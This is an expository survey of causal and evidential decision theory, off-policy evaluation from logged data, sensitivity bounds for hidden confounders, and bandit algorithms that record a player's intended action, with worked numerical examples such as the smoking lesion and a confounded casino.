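The switch used to explain rule 2 also suggests another reading of the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. In *Conditioning and Intervening*, Meek and Glymour (1994) argue that much of the dispute is misplaced, because it depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about. Stern quotes them as saying that where the two sides recommend different acts, "they differ about whether an action is an intervention".

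On this proposal, everyone maximises conditional expected utility, but agents can represent their options differently. One agent's options are values of I, a variable that has no causes in the graph and sets whether the agent smokes. The only path from I to cancer runs through smoking and the lesion, and smoking is a collider on it, so I is independent of both the lesion and cancer until the agent observes whether they smoke. Conditioning on I = smoke therefore gives a cancer risk of 0.14 and a value of −0.4, compared with a value of −1.4 for I = abstain. Another agent, who regards their smoking as an ordinary event with the same causes as everyone else's, conditions on the event itself and gets −1.75 for smoking and −0.76 for abstaining.

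Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) extended the proposal to agents who have evidence about the effects of their own choices, perhaps from a crystal ball. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells an agent that their lungs will blacken. As Stern describes Hitchcock's solution, the agent should first intervene on smoking in the graph and then condition on the news. Blackened lungs block the path from smoking to cancer, so the risk is the same whether or not the agent smokes, and they no longer have a reason to abstain. Conditioning first would give a different answer, because it would treat the news as a prediction about what would happen if the agent did not intervene.

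Stern found that this order of operations doesn't always give the causal theorist's answer. In an example by Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door, unless the door is already down, in which case he will walk in. Your crystal ball shows your door broken tomorrow morning. If you kick it down yourself now, your chance of being burgled is 1 in 1,000, but if you don't, the burglar will probably be the one who breaks it, even though kicking the door doesn't affect which house he picks.

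Rule 2 applies to this example because nothing in the graph causes the kick. The conditional and interventional values given the broken door are therefore equal, but both are higher for kicking. Their equality shows that the kick and the burglary have no hidden common cause. The kick may still do nothing to prevent the burglary, because both values are conditioned on the broken door, which the kick would cause. The same pattern occurs in medicine. Among babies with low birth weight, mortality is lower for those whose mothers smoked, because the other causes of low birth weight are more dangerous. This gives a pregnant woman no reason to start smoking, even if she knows that her baby will be underweight.

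Stern's solution is to treat the news that the door will be broken as an intervention too, as if something outside the graph had broken it. The chance of being burgled is then 1 in 1,000 whether or not you kick. But you haven't learned that the door will break for reasons unrelated to your choice. Stern concedes that this solution departs from the usual Bayesian rule of conditioning on what you have learned, and that it may be the start of a new argument against causal decision theory.

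### Uncertainty about the causal probabilities

The proposal has another gap, which arises even without a crystal ball. A causal graph constrains the actual probabilities of events, but an agent who is unsure what those probabilities are can rationally treat causally unrelated variables as correlated. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* illustrates this with two forecasters. One gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai a chance of 0.8 each, and the other gives each a chance of 0.4. Both forecasters treat the two events as independent. If you think the forecasters are equally likely to be right, your probability of bad air is 0.6. Seeing rain in New Orleans makes the first forecaster more credible, which raises that probability to about 0.67.

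The same can happen with one's own choice. Schwarz (2017), in the blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, considers an agent who gives equal credence to two hypotheses. An intervention to act and a desirable outcome are independent on both hypotheses, and each has probability 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The agent should initially give the outcome a probability of 0.5. Conditional on intervening, that probability rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because the intervention is evidence for the first hypothesis. An agent who maximises conditional value would therefore intervene even though doing so has no effect on the outcome.

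Stern's earlier decision theory, from 2017, calculates the value of each intervention under each causal hypothesis, then averages the results, weighted by the agent's current credences. The outcome then has probability 0.5 for both options. Schwarz points out that this averaging is essentially the causal decision theory of Lewis and Skyrms. If the hypotheses also specify the state of the world, such as what is in the opaque box, the averaging gives the causal theorist's answer without any mention of interventions.

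In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to keep the simpler rule by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. One possible restriction is that the agent must be certain of their chance of choosing each option. If both of Schwarz's hypotheses give the intervention the same chance, then intervening isn't evidence for either, and the outcome keeps its probability of 0.5. This reasoning is similar to the propensity theorem's, with uncertainty about the causal probabilities in the role of the confounder. A stronger restriction is that all of the options must have equal chances. Stern argues that this would also exclude cases like the broken door, because learning about an effect of the choice shifts the chances away from equality. It would also exclude the smoker with a 0.875 chance of smoking. Stern recognises that this condition is demanding, since people often come to a decision already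 inclined one way by upbringing or personality.

### Whether a choice is an intervention

Meek and Glymour's reinterpretation doesn't settle how agents should represent their own choices. In Newcomb's problem, agents who regard their choice as an intervention must assume that the predictor can't foresee it, despite the predictor's long record of success. Stern accepts that agents in this problem should be confident that they are not intervening. The causal theorist can reply that norms of rationality apply only to genuine choices, and that a choice is genuine only if no other factor under consideration causes it. On this view, agents should choose as if they were intervening, however unlikely they think that is.

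Schwarz objects that an intervention in the technical sense may not exist. If an agent's disposition completely determines what it does, and the predictor errs only because it sees that disposition imperfectly, then nothing influences the act independently of the disposition. Robots may be in this position, and people want a decision theory that applies to robots. Even where an independent influence exists, it may not be the agent's decision. For example, if random electrical fluctuations in the muscles sometimes make people take one box, those fluctuations count as interventions in the graph.

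Schwarz's objection is strong against the claim that every choice is an intervention. Some choices clearly are, such as one made by a random device unrelated to anything else in the problem. For others, whether the causes of the choice also affect the outcome is a factual question. Telling the agent to ignore those causes assumes the causal theorist's answer, and an evidentialist who believes that they affect the outcome has no reason to accept it. But an agent who observes all the direct causes of its choice doesn't have to take a side, because rule 2 makes the values of observing the action and intervening on it equal even though the choice is not an intervention.

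### The option of leaving things alone

Vassend argues that causal reasoning involves more than conditioning on confounders. The example is a system in which a component X normally tracks a condition U, and the system works if and only if the two match. The two states of U are about equally likely. Someone who doesn't know the state of U can force X into its first state, force it into its second, or leave the system alone.

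Suppose X matches U 90% of the time. Left alone, the system works with probability 0.9. Forcing X into either state cuts its link with U, so the system then works with probability 0.5. The best option is to leave it alone, and Vassend thinks that the natural way to reach this conclusion is to combine two claims:

- Leaving the system alone doesn't change the probability that it works.
- Interfering in either way lowers that probability.

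Vassend argues that an evidentialist can't accept both claims. In terms of conditional probabilities, they mean that P(works | leave alone) equals P(works), while P(works | force X) is lower than P(works) for either setting. But P(works) is a weighted average of these three conditional probabilities. If one equals P(works) and the other two are lower, their weighted average must be lower than P(works), which is a contradiction. Conditioning on a confounder doesn't help, and this example has no plausible confounder of the agent's choice.

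The proof requires interfering to have a positive weight. If leaving the system alone has a weight of 1, the average is 0.9 and both claims are true. Vassend does not assume that agents assign probabilities to their own acts, and requires only that some set of weights reproduce P(works), which this set does. The contradiction therefore arises only for an agent who regards interfering as a real possibility, as someone deciding whether to interfere usually does.

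For that agent, the evidentialist can say that leaving the system alone changes the probability. Vassend replies with the example of a computer that fails about once every three weeks, so its owner gives it a 2/3 chance of getting through the next week. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that the owner will try to fix it, and that trying would cut its chance to 1/3. The overall probability is then 1/2, and leaving the computer alone raises it to 2/3. Vassend finds it strange that owners should have to consider their own future behaviour before saying how likely the computer is to work. But the forecast should depend on whether the owner tries to fix the computer, because trying would make it less likely to work.

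A more direct reply adds the act to the model as a variable with three values and an arrow into X. The conditional probabilities of success are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, so an evidentialist leaves the system alone. Vassend accepts that this gives the right answer, but objects that it needs two distributions, one for the undisturbed system and one for the system that includes the agent, and that only causal ideas explain how they differ. If evidentialists may choose probabilities this way, they could also stipulate that the probability of cancer given smoking is whatever it would be under an intervention, and the dispute would disappear.

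The reply is stronger than this objection implies, because the distribution for the undisturbed system is the larger distribution conditional on not intervening. Stern notes that Meek and Glymour's own intervention variable includes a value for not intervening. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, similarly argues that probabilities after an intervention are a particular kind of conditional probability. The computer's owner can still use its past record as evidence of how it behaves when nobody interferes. The larger distribution is also not an arbitrary stipulation. If people have tried all three acts on many such systems without knowing the state of U, the frequencies will be close to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. In the smoking case, by contrast, the stipulated probability would contradict the recorded frequencies.

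Vassend's argument is strongest when nobody has interfered before. In that case, the system has worked 90% of the time whichever state X was in, so someone who conditions on the state of X would expect forcing it to be harmless. To predict the drop to 0.5, they must know that forcing X breaks its link with U and that going to the cinema does not. The past frequencies don't contain this information, so it has to come from the causal graph or from trying the acts.

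## Learning from logs with known and unknown choice probabilities (from 2000)

Trying out an action can be expensive or dangerous. A shop could lose sales while testing a new rule for recommending clothes, and a hospital can't test a treatment plan on patients just to see what happens. But both have large records of what happened under their old rules. Off-policy evaluation uses records produced under an old rule, the logging policy, to estimate how well a different rule, the target policy, would do. This estimates an interventional value, because adopting the target policy replaces whatever used to cause the actions.

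### Weighting by the choice probabilities

Let x be everything the logging policy responded to, b(a|x) the probability with which it chose action a, and π(a|x) the probability with which the target policy would choose it. Importance weighting multiplies each recorded outcome by π(a|x)/b(a|x), so actions that were rarer in the log than they would be under the target policy count for more. The weighted average is the target policy's value:

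E[R × π(A|x)/b(A|x) | x] = Σₐ b(a|x) × π(a|x)/b(a|x) × E[R | do(a), x] = Σₐ π(a|x) × E[R | do(a), x]

The first step holds because x includes every direct cause of the action. The second holds because the logging probabilities cancel. The weight depends on x only through the two probabilities, so an analyst whose log stores b(a|x) beside each action doesn't need any part of x that the target policy doesn't depend on.

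This method recovered the smoking risk earlier without any record of the lesion, and it also works in the version with the craving. Among the 4,000 people, 329 smokers whose probability of smoking was 0.875 got cancer, as did 23 smokers whose probability was 0.125. If the target policy is "everyone smokes", weighting these cases by 1/0.875 and 1/0.125 gives an estimated cancer risk of 560/4,000, or 0.14.

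Suppose instead that the log contains only each person's own reading of their craving, which is right 80% of the time. The analyst can then estimate the choice probabilities from the fraction of people with each reading who smoked, which is 0.563 for a positive reading and 0.186 for a negative one.

| What the log contains besides acts and outcomes | Estimated risk if everyone smoked | Estimated risk if everyone abstained |
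|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.275 | 0.076 |
| The 80%-accurate reading | 0.232 | 0.082 |
| The true choice probabilities | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The reading removes only part of the error. Smoking still seems to add 0.15 to the risk, which is above the 0.1 at which abstaining becomes better, so the recommendation is still wrong.

Knowing the true probabilities lets one recover the interventional value, but the raw average for smokers is still 0.275. The observational and interventional values become equal only if one also conditions on the recorded probability, as in the propensity theorem.

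Weighting fails without positivity. If nobody with the craving ever abstains, the only abstainers are 2,590 people without it, 161 of whom got cancer. Weighting them by 1/0.875 gives 184 cancers, and dividing by 4,000 puts the risk of abstaining at 0.046, but the true risk is 0.14. The problem is detectable in this case because the weights add up to 2,960 people instead of 4,000, but no reweighting can supply outcomes for the missing 1,040.

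### Sequences of choices

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, brought importance weighting to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. They assumed that the learner sees the full state and that the logging policy gives every action some chance in every state. The weight for a whole episode is the product of the weights for its steps:

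w = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/b(a_T|s_T)

This is because the probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each new state. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel when one episode probability is divided by the other. They would also cancel if the logging policy had responded to a hidden variable, provided that b were the true probability given that variable. In the earlier two-step example, people took the second action with probability 0.9 in the bad state and 0.1 in the good one. Dividing by these probabilities turns the 162 and 7 cases of harm into 180 and 70, which gives the g-formula's answer of 0.25, and the log need not record the state.

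Earlier rewards can be weighted by fewer ratios. Given what has happened so far, each later ratio averages Σ b × π/b = Σ π = 1, so the third reward needs only the first three ratios. Precup and colleagues proved that this per-decision version has the same expected value as weighting every reward by all the ratios in the episode.

The main difficulty is variance. If a coin toss chooses between two actions at each step, only one ten-step episode in 1,024 follows a given sequence of actions, and only about one twenty-step episode in a million does. Precup and colleagues measured the effect in 100 randomly generated environments with 100 states and two actions each. The target policy chose the first action 80% of the time, and the logging policy chose it either 50% or 20% of the time. Ordinary importance weighting learned slowly and had high variance over 1,000 episodes.

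With the paper's probabilities, the average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight grows quickly with the number of steps. Between one step and ten, it rises from 1.36 to about 22 if the log's choices are even, and from 3.25 to about 131,000 if the log has the opposite preference. In the second case, a handful of episodes determine the estimate. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes did much better in the tests, but it introduces a bias that disappears as the data grow.

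### Doubly robust estimates

A doubly robust estimate reduces the variance by predicting the outcomes first and weighting only the prediction errors. Let q̂(x, a) be the predicted outcome of action a, and q̂(x, π) its average under the target policy. The estimate is the average over the log of

q̂(x, π) + π(A|x)/b(A|x) × (R − q̂(x, A))

Suppose all outcomes lie between 99 and 101 and one person in eight takes the action of interest. Plain weighting averages many zeros with some numbers near 800. If the prediction is 100 for everyone, the doubly robust estimate averages numbers between 92 and 108.

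The name comes from a second property. The estimate is still right if either the weights or the predictions are wrong, as long as the other is right. When the predictions are right, their errors average zero whatever the weights, and when only the weights are right, the second term corrects the predictions. For example, an analyst who has the true choice probabilities but predicts a cancer risk of 0.275 for every smoker still gets 0.14, because the weighted errors average −0.135.

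*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extended the method to sequences by correcting the prediction at each step. This helps when the predictions are good, but the corrections still contain products of ratios, so long horizons remain difficult.

Double robustness does not protect against a hidden confounder when the analyst has to estimate the choice probabilities, because the confounder makes both the predictions and the weights wrong. When the analyst has only the noisy reading of the craving, the predicted risks for smokers are 0.334 and 0.176. The prediction errors average zero within each reading, so the estimate is again 0.232.

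### A test on a shopping site

Checking an off-policy estimate requires comparing it with the target policy's actual performance. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released data that make this comparison possible. For seven days in November 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN chose at random between two policies each time it showed a user recommendations. One policy picked items uniformly at random, while the other, Bernoulli Thompson sampling, favoured items that had attracted clicks but kept some randomness.

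| Campaign | Items | Impressions, random policy | Click rate | Impressions, Thompson sampling | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 1,374,327 | 0.35% | 12,168,084 | 0.50% |
| Men's | 34 | 452,949 | 0.51% | 4,077,727 | 0.67% |
| Women's | 46 | 864,585 | 0.48% | 7,765,497 | 0.64% |

The test is to predict one policy's click rate from the other policy's log, then compare the prediction with the rate the first policy achieved. In the campaign with all items, using the random policy's log without weights would give a prediction of 0.35% for a policy that achieved 0.50%. A good estimator has to correct that error using about 4,800 clicks.

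The log includes the probability of showing each item in each position. Thompson sampling doesn't calculate these probabilities when it chooses items, so Saito and colleagues estimated them by simulating the policy many times. They also assumed that a click depends only on the item and its position, though users saw three items at once. Randomisation doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds. If a jacket gets fewer clicks beside a cheaper jacket, a new policy that changes which items appear together could perform differently from the estimate, even with perfect weights.

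The sizes in the table show why even a very large log can be too small. If a policy always shows the same item, only about 17,000 of the random policy's 1.37 million impressions show that item. With a click rate of 0.5%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.11 percentage points, compared with about 0.01 if the policy were run directly for 1.37 million impressions. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) describes the usual compromise, in which companies screen candidates with logs and make the final decision with a randomised online test.

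A company can also choose its logging probabilities with later evaluation in mind. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) works out which probabilities minimise the expected squared error of the weighted estimate. If the company doesn't yet know which policies it will want to evaluate, it must spread its choices over many actions, and some of those actions will give users worse recommendations.

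### Systems that keep no probabilities, or have none

Many automated systems choose at random without recording the probabilities. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, explain that technology firms often don't record them because calculating a probability for every item in a large catalogue takes a lot of computing power. They propose logging instead one item the system could have shown but didn't, along with that item's probability relative to that of the item shown.

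Suppose a system has narrowed its choice to two replies and is three times as likely to show the first as the second. The choice between them is then a randomised experiment with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. An analyst can use these probabilities to weight each outcome without knowing why the system selected that pair or what information it had about the user. Athey and colleagues prove that pairs like these identify average effects even when unrecorded facts about users influence both which pair is chosen and the outcome.

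They identify the effect of whole replies, not of a single feature. If friendly replies also tend to be longer, the estimate combines the effects of friendliness and length. This estimate is useful to a company deciding whether to steer its system towards the friendly replies it already produces, but it doesn't show what would happen if the replies became friendlier and nothing else changed.

Other systems do not choose randomly. An advertising auction typically shows the winning advertisement with probability 1 and every other with probability 0, which rules out importance weighting. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) replaces the missing probabilities with those of a statistical model developed for optimising bids, and finds that the resulting estimates closely match online experiments. *Beyond IPS* (2026) evaluates advertising systems by replaying candidate policies on logged situations, and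 assumes that a given impression has the same distribution of rewards under the old and new policies. Both methods rely on an assumption in place of random choices. The agreement with online experiments supports that assumption for the systems tested, but it may not hold if a new policy chooses advertisements unlike any in the log.

### Bounds when the log leaves out a confounder

Human decision-makers don't have known choice probabilities, and they use information that nobody writes down. A doctor, for example, notices how ill a patient looks. If that impression affects both the treatment and the record of who recovers, the log doesn't determine the value of a new policy, though it may still rule some values out.

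Without the craving or any probabilities, we can still find ranges for the risks in the smoking example by the same reasoning as in the two-step example. The risk if everyone smoked is between 0.088 (if none of the 680 abstainers would have got cancer) and 0.768 (if all of them would). The risk if everyone abstained is between 0.052 and 0.372. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. With two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, the range for the difference in risk always includes zero, so these bounds can never show that one action is better. In this example, the difference is between −0.284 and 0.716.

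To get narrower ranges, one has to limit how strongly the hidden variable affects the choice. This idea dates from a 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues on smoking and lung cancer, the subject of Fisher's suggestion about genes. The modern version, the marginal sensitivity model, comes from a 2006 paper by Zhiqiang Tan. As Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, state it, there is a number Γ of at least 1 such that

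1/Γ ≤ (odds of the action given the records) / (odds given the records and the hidden variable) ≤ Γ

If Γ = 1, the hidden variable has no influence on the choice. In the smoking example, the recorded odds of smoking are 320 to 680. If Γ = 2, each smoker's true weight lies between 2.06 and 5.25, and the weights must add up to 1,000. The risk is 0.18 if the 88 smokers with cancer get the smallest weight and 0.46 if they get the largest.

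| Limit on Γ | Risk if everyone smoked | Risk if everyone abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.18 to 0.46 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| 3.6 | 0.14 to 0.63 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| 8.5 | 0.11 to 0.71 | 0.05 to 0.26 |
| None | 0.088 to 0.768 | 0.052 to 0.372 |

The ranges first meet at about Γ = 3.6, so a hidden cause of that strength could explain the entire correlation. The lesion is stronger and raises the odds of smoking from 0.47 to 4, a factor of 8.5. An analyst who was sure that no hidden cause could change the odds by more than a factor of 2 would wrongly conclude that smoking causes cancer, and the true risk of 0.14 would be outside both ranges.

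A range can be narrow only because the analyst set Γ too low. With Γ = 1.1, for example, the range for smoking is 0.26 to 0.29, which is wrong. This is a problem for *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which recommends trusting an estimate if its range is narrow and collecting more data if it is wide.

Analysts can't determine the right value of Γ from the log. They usually ask experts, but a partial experiment can sometimes help. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses a US job-training study that assigned eligibility for the programme at random and let people decide whether to take part. The random assignment gives separate bounds on the programme's effect, which serve as a benchmark for how far to relax the assumption of no hidden confounder.

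### Hidden information in a sequence of decisions

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, showed that even slight confounding becomes serious when it affects every decision. In their example, a hidden coin toss sets the outcome to 1 for heads and 0 for tails. At each step, the logging policy takes an action with probability √Γ/(1 + √Γ) after heads and 1/(1 + √Γ) after tails. The actions don't affect the outcome, so every policy has a value of 0.5.

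If Γ = 2, these probabilities are 0.59 and 0.41. The average outcome is 0.59 among cases where the logging policy took the action once, 0.85 among those with five actions in a row, and 0.97 among those with ten. An evaluator who estimated the choice probabilities from the recorded history would report these averages as the value of always acting. The odds in favour of heads are Γ^(T/2) after T steps, so the error grows exponentially until the estimate is close to 1.

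Γ has a slightly different meaning here, because it compares the odds for two people with different hidden values. For the smoking lesion, Γ is 16, since the odds are 4 for one hidden value and 0.25 for the other.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore studied cases where hidden information affects only one decision, at a known step. Their method finds the worst case among weights that average 1. It does this by fitting a prediction that counts squared errors Γ times as heavily when the outcome falls below the prediction. A simpler bound, which multiplies every favourable outcome by 1/Γ and every unfavourable one by Γ, is too pessimistic because those weights would not average 1.

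They tested the method in two medical simulations. The first concerned sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and compared giving antibiotics at the start of treatment with not giving them. An emergency doctor had told them that unrecorded factors often affect both this first decision and how the patient fares. They assumed that the hospital's highly trained staff follow standard protocols after the first decision. The simulated patients had up to five rounds of treatment. Antibiotics really were better, but with confounding of Γ = 2 in the data, standard estimates exaggerated their benefit. With confounding of Γ = 5, the new bounds still showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. The simple bounds stopped showing this at 1.75.

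The second simulation concerned children with autism who speak very little. One policy began with language therapy and added a speech-generating device after 12 weeks for children who were making slow progress. The other used the device throughout. At week 12, the simulated clinicians gave the device to children they thought would benefit, based on information that was not recorded. In one version, the first policy was worse, but the standard estimate ranked it higher. The new bounds for Γ = 2 showed that confounding alone could explain its apparent advantage. In another version, the first policy was better, and the bounds confirmed this for any Γ up to 4.2.

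These results are encouraging when an expert makes one judgement and a protocol governs the rest, but less so when a doctor sees the same patient every day and uses the same unrecorded impression each time. The method also has the usual problems of importance weighting, and Namkoong and colleagues found estimation difficult beyond about ten steps.

### Later methods

*Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) allows a hidden confounder at every step but assumes that the environment draws a new one each time, so the recorded state still contains everything from the past that matters for the future. One can then compute the worst case at each step, working backwards from the last. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a similar calculation as the usual recursion for values minus a penalty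 based on the average of the worst outcomes. The coin-toss example violates this assumption because the same hidden coin influences every action.

For a single decision, Hess and colleagues derived an exact formula for the narrowest valid range under the marginal sensitivity model, and used it to choose the policy with the best worst case. In their simulations, lower outcomes are better, and a policy's score is its average outcome minus that of a random policy. The table gives the scores for three strengths of confounding, and the two robust methods received the true strength each time.

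| Method | Γ = 2 | Γ = 6 | Γ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard doubly robust | −1.30 | −0.18 | −0.04 |
| Earlier robust method (Kallus and Zhou) | −1.21 | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| Hess and colleagues | −1.12 | −0.89 | −0.30 |

Caution slightly reduces performance when confounding is weak and improves it a lot when confounding is strong. Choosing the wrong Γ did limited harm. When the true value was 7, the new method beat the standard one even with Γ set to 100.

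Hess and colleagues also used data from the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. They created confounding by deleting 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removing blood pressure from the data. Because the original trial was randomised, they could check the learned policies against it. Their method found the best policy of those compared when Γ was set to 24. If the four treatments were about equally common, the deletions changed the odds of any treatment by a factor of about 3 at most, so 24 was far above the true strength of the confounding, and they could not have known to choose it without the original trial.

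*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) has the analyst specify which steps may be confounded and which states can follow which, instead of choosing Γ. The method then gives the narrowest range of values consistent with those assumptions. If no step is confounded, it reduces to the g-formula. In an example with a biomarker, allowing for confounding changed which treatment plan came out best. The method applies only to confounding within a single step, so it too excludes a hidden trait that influences a series of decisions.

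With additional measurements, it is sometimes possible to get a single estimate instead of bounds. *A Unified Framework of Policy Learning for Contextual Bandit with Confounding Bias* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers two kinds, instruments and proxies. An instrument affects the outcome only through the action, as a randomly mailed invitation to a training course might. Proxies are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden confounder. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that an algorithm using proxies earned 65% more reward under confounding in their tests. Both approaches require assumptions about the hidden variable that can't be fully checked from the log, for example that the invitation itself doesn't motivate people to look for work.

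Confounded logs can also speed up later experiments. *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data* (Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) describes old chemotherapy records that omit, for privacy, socioeconomic details that doctors may have considered. A new system can see those details and learn by treating patients. The old records can't determine how each feature affects the outcome, but if the outcome depends linearly on the features, they provide one equation for each recorded feature. With ten features, six of them recorded, the system has four unknowns left to learn for each treatment instead of ten. To use the equations, the system also needs the correlations between recorded and missing features among patients who received each treatment, which it can learn by asking doctors what they would have prescribed.

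## Bandit players whose impulses are confounded (from 2015)

A doctor's preferred prescription is also a clue to things that only the doctor noticed. A learner that records this preference, and sometimes chooses something else, can find out when following it is a mistake. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) applied this idea to the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or arms, without knowing how often each one pays. Each play earns a reward and teaches the player something about that arm, so the player must balance exploring the arms against playing the best one found so far.

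### The greedy casino

Bareinboim and colleagues retell this example in their 2026 monograph. A casino has two machines, M1 and M2, one of which is blinking. Without realising it, sober gamblers lean towards the machine that isn't blinking and drunk gamblers towards the one that is. Half the gamblers are drunk, and each machine is equally likely to be the one blinking. The machines can detect drunkenness, and the casino sets the chance of winning accordingly. An asterisk marks the machine the gambler's impulse favours.

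| Gambler | Blinking machine | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | M2 | 0.10* | 0.50 |
| Sober | M1 | 0.50 | 0.10* |
| Drunk | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Drunk | M1 | 0.20* | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their impulse win 10% of the time if sober and 20% if drunk. Counting a win as 1, each machine has a conditional value of (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. Its interventional value, the average result when a coin toss picks the machine, is the average of its whole column, which is 0.30 for both machines. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. State inspectors check this by paying random gamblers to play a random machine. They measure a rate of 30% and find nothing wrong, although ordinary customers win only 15% of the time.

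Both kinds of average make the machines look equally good. The difference between them appears only when one separates the gamblers by impulse.

| | Impulse to play M1 | Impulse to play M2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays M1 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Plays M2 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The conditional values lie on the diagonal because ordinary gamblers play the machine they lean towards. The interventional values are the row averages. But a gambler needs to compare the two entries in their own column, where the machine they don't lean towards pays three times as often as the one they do.

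Bareinboim and colleagues therefore proposed a criterion that uses the intended action, a′, as evidence. The player should choose the action a that maximises

E[R(a) | intended action = a′]

They called this the regret decision criterion, and the 2026 monograph renames it the counterfactual decision criterion. It measures how people who were about to do a′ would fare, on average, if they did a instead.

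Ordinary randomised exploration can't answer that question, because it averages over the impulses:

E[R | do(a)] = Σ P(a′) × E[R(a) | intended action = a′] = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.30

A bandit program that assigns machines without recording impulses estimates this average correctly, as Schulte and Poupart would expect of an online learner. With more plays the estimate becomes more precise, but the program never learns that gamblers should switch machines.

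With only two machines, one can fill in the missing entries by combining the inspectors' trial with records from the casino floor. The calculation is the same one that gave the cancer rate for people made to smoke against their will: (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15)/0.5 = 0.45. With three machines, each row of the table has three entries. The floor records give one of them and the trial gives the row's average, which leaves two unknowns and one equation. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) therefore treats rewards under a particular player's hidden conditions as a third kind of data and combines it with observational and experimental data.

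### Simulations

Bareinboim and colleagues tested the criterion with Thompson sampling, a common bandit algorithm. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payout rate, draws one number from each distribution, and plays the arm with the highest draw. They compared three versions:

- Standard Thompson sampling ignored the impulse.
- A contextual version kept separate distributions for each impulse.
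- Causal Thompson Sampling also kept them separate, but began with the floor records, which show how well it pays to follow each impulse. It also gave extra weight to the arm that looked better so far.

Each round had 1,000 plays, and the results are averages over 1,000 rounds. For each play, the simulation drew the gambler's drunkenness and the blinking machine at random, worked out the resulting impulse, and showed the player only the impulse.

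In a second game, gamblers with an impulse to play M1 win 40% of the time on M1 and 60% on M2, while those with an impulse to play M2 win 30% on M1 and 15% on M2. M1 wins far more often in the floor records (40% against 15%), but M2 wins slightly more often in a randomised trial (37.5% against 35%). The best rule is again to play against the impulse, which wins 45% of the time.

The table shows each method's regret, the total payout it lost compared with always playing the best machine for the gambler's actual situation.

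| Method | Regret in the casino | Regret in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Contextual version | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson Sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The standard method performs in the casino as the arithmetic predicts. It wins 30% of the time instead of 45%, an average shortfall of 0.15 wins per play, or 150 wins over 1,000 plays.

Most of the improvement comes from recording the impulse. The further gain from the causal version is harder to interpret, because the contextual version didn't use the floor records. An anonymous referee questioned this in NIPS's published reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, and argued that once the intention can be measured, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, in which the player sees some relevant facts before choosing. The reply agreed that conditioning on the intention was the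 essence of the proposal, but said that the distinction between intended and executed actions was new, as was the use of floor records to speed up learning.

Another referee asked what happens when the impulse is unrelated to the payouts. Then a learner that keeps separate estimates for each impulse divides its data for no benefit. The monograph's upper limits on regret give a rough idea of how much worse it may do. The limit grows in proportion to the number of arms for a learner that records intentions, but only with the square root of that number for one that doesn't. With ten arms, the limit is about three times as high for the learner that records them.

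### When recording the impulse restores equality

The 2026 monograph by Bareinboim and colleagues turns the idea into an experimental procedure:

1. Let the player form an intention, interrupt them before they act, and record it.
2. For a fixed number of trials, choose the executed action uniformly at random.
3. Average the rewards for each combination of intended and executed action.
4. From then on, choose the action with the best average for the current intention.

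An ordinary randomised trial omits the recording. With the intention on record, the observational and interventional values of the executed action agree within each group:

E[R | A=a, intended a′] = E[R | do(A=a), intended a′]

This follows from Pearl's rule 2. The hidden causes can influence the executed action only through the intention, so recording the intention blocks every back-door path. The intention doesn't have to reveal the hidden causes. For example, a gambler with an impulse to play M1 is still equally likely to be sober or drunk.

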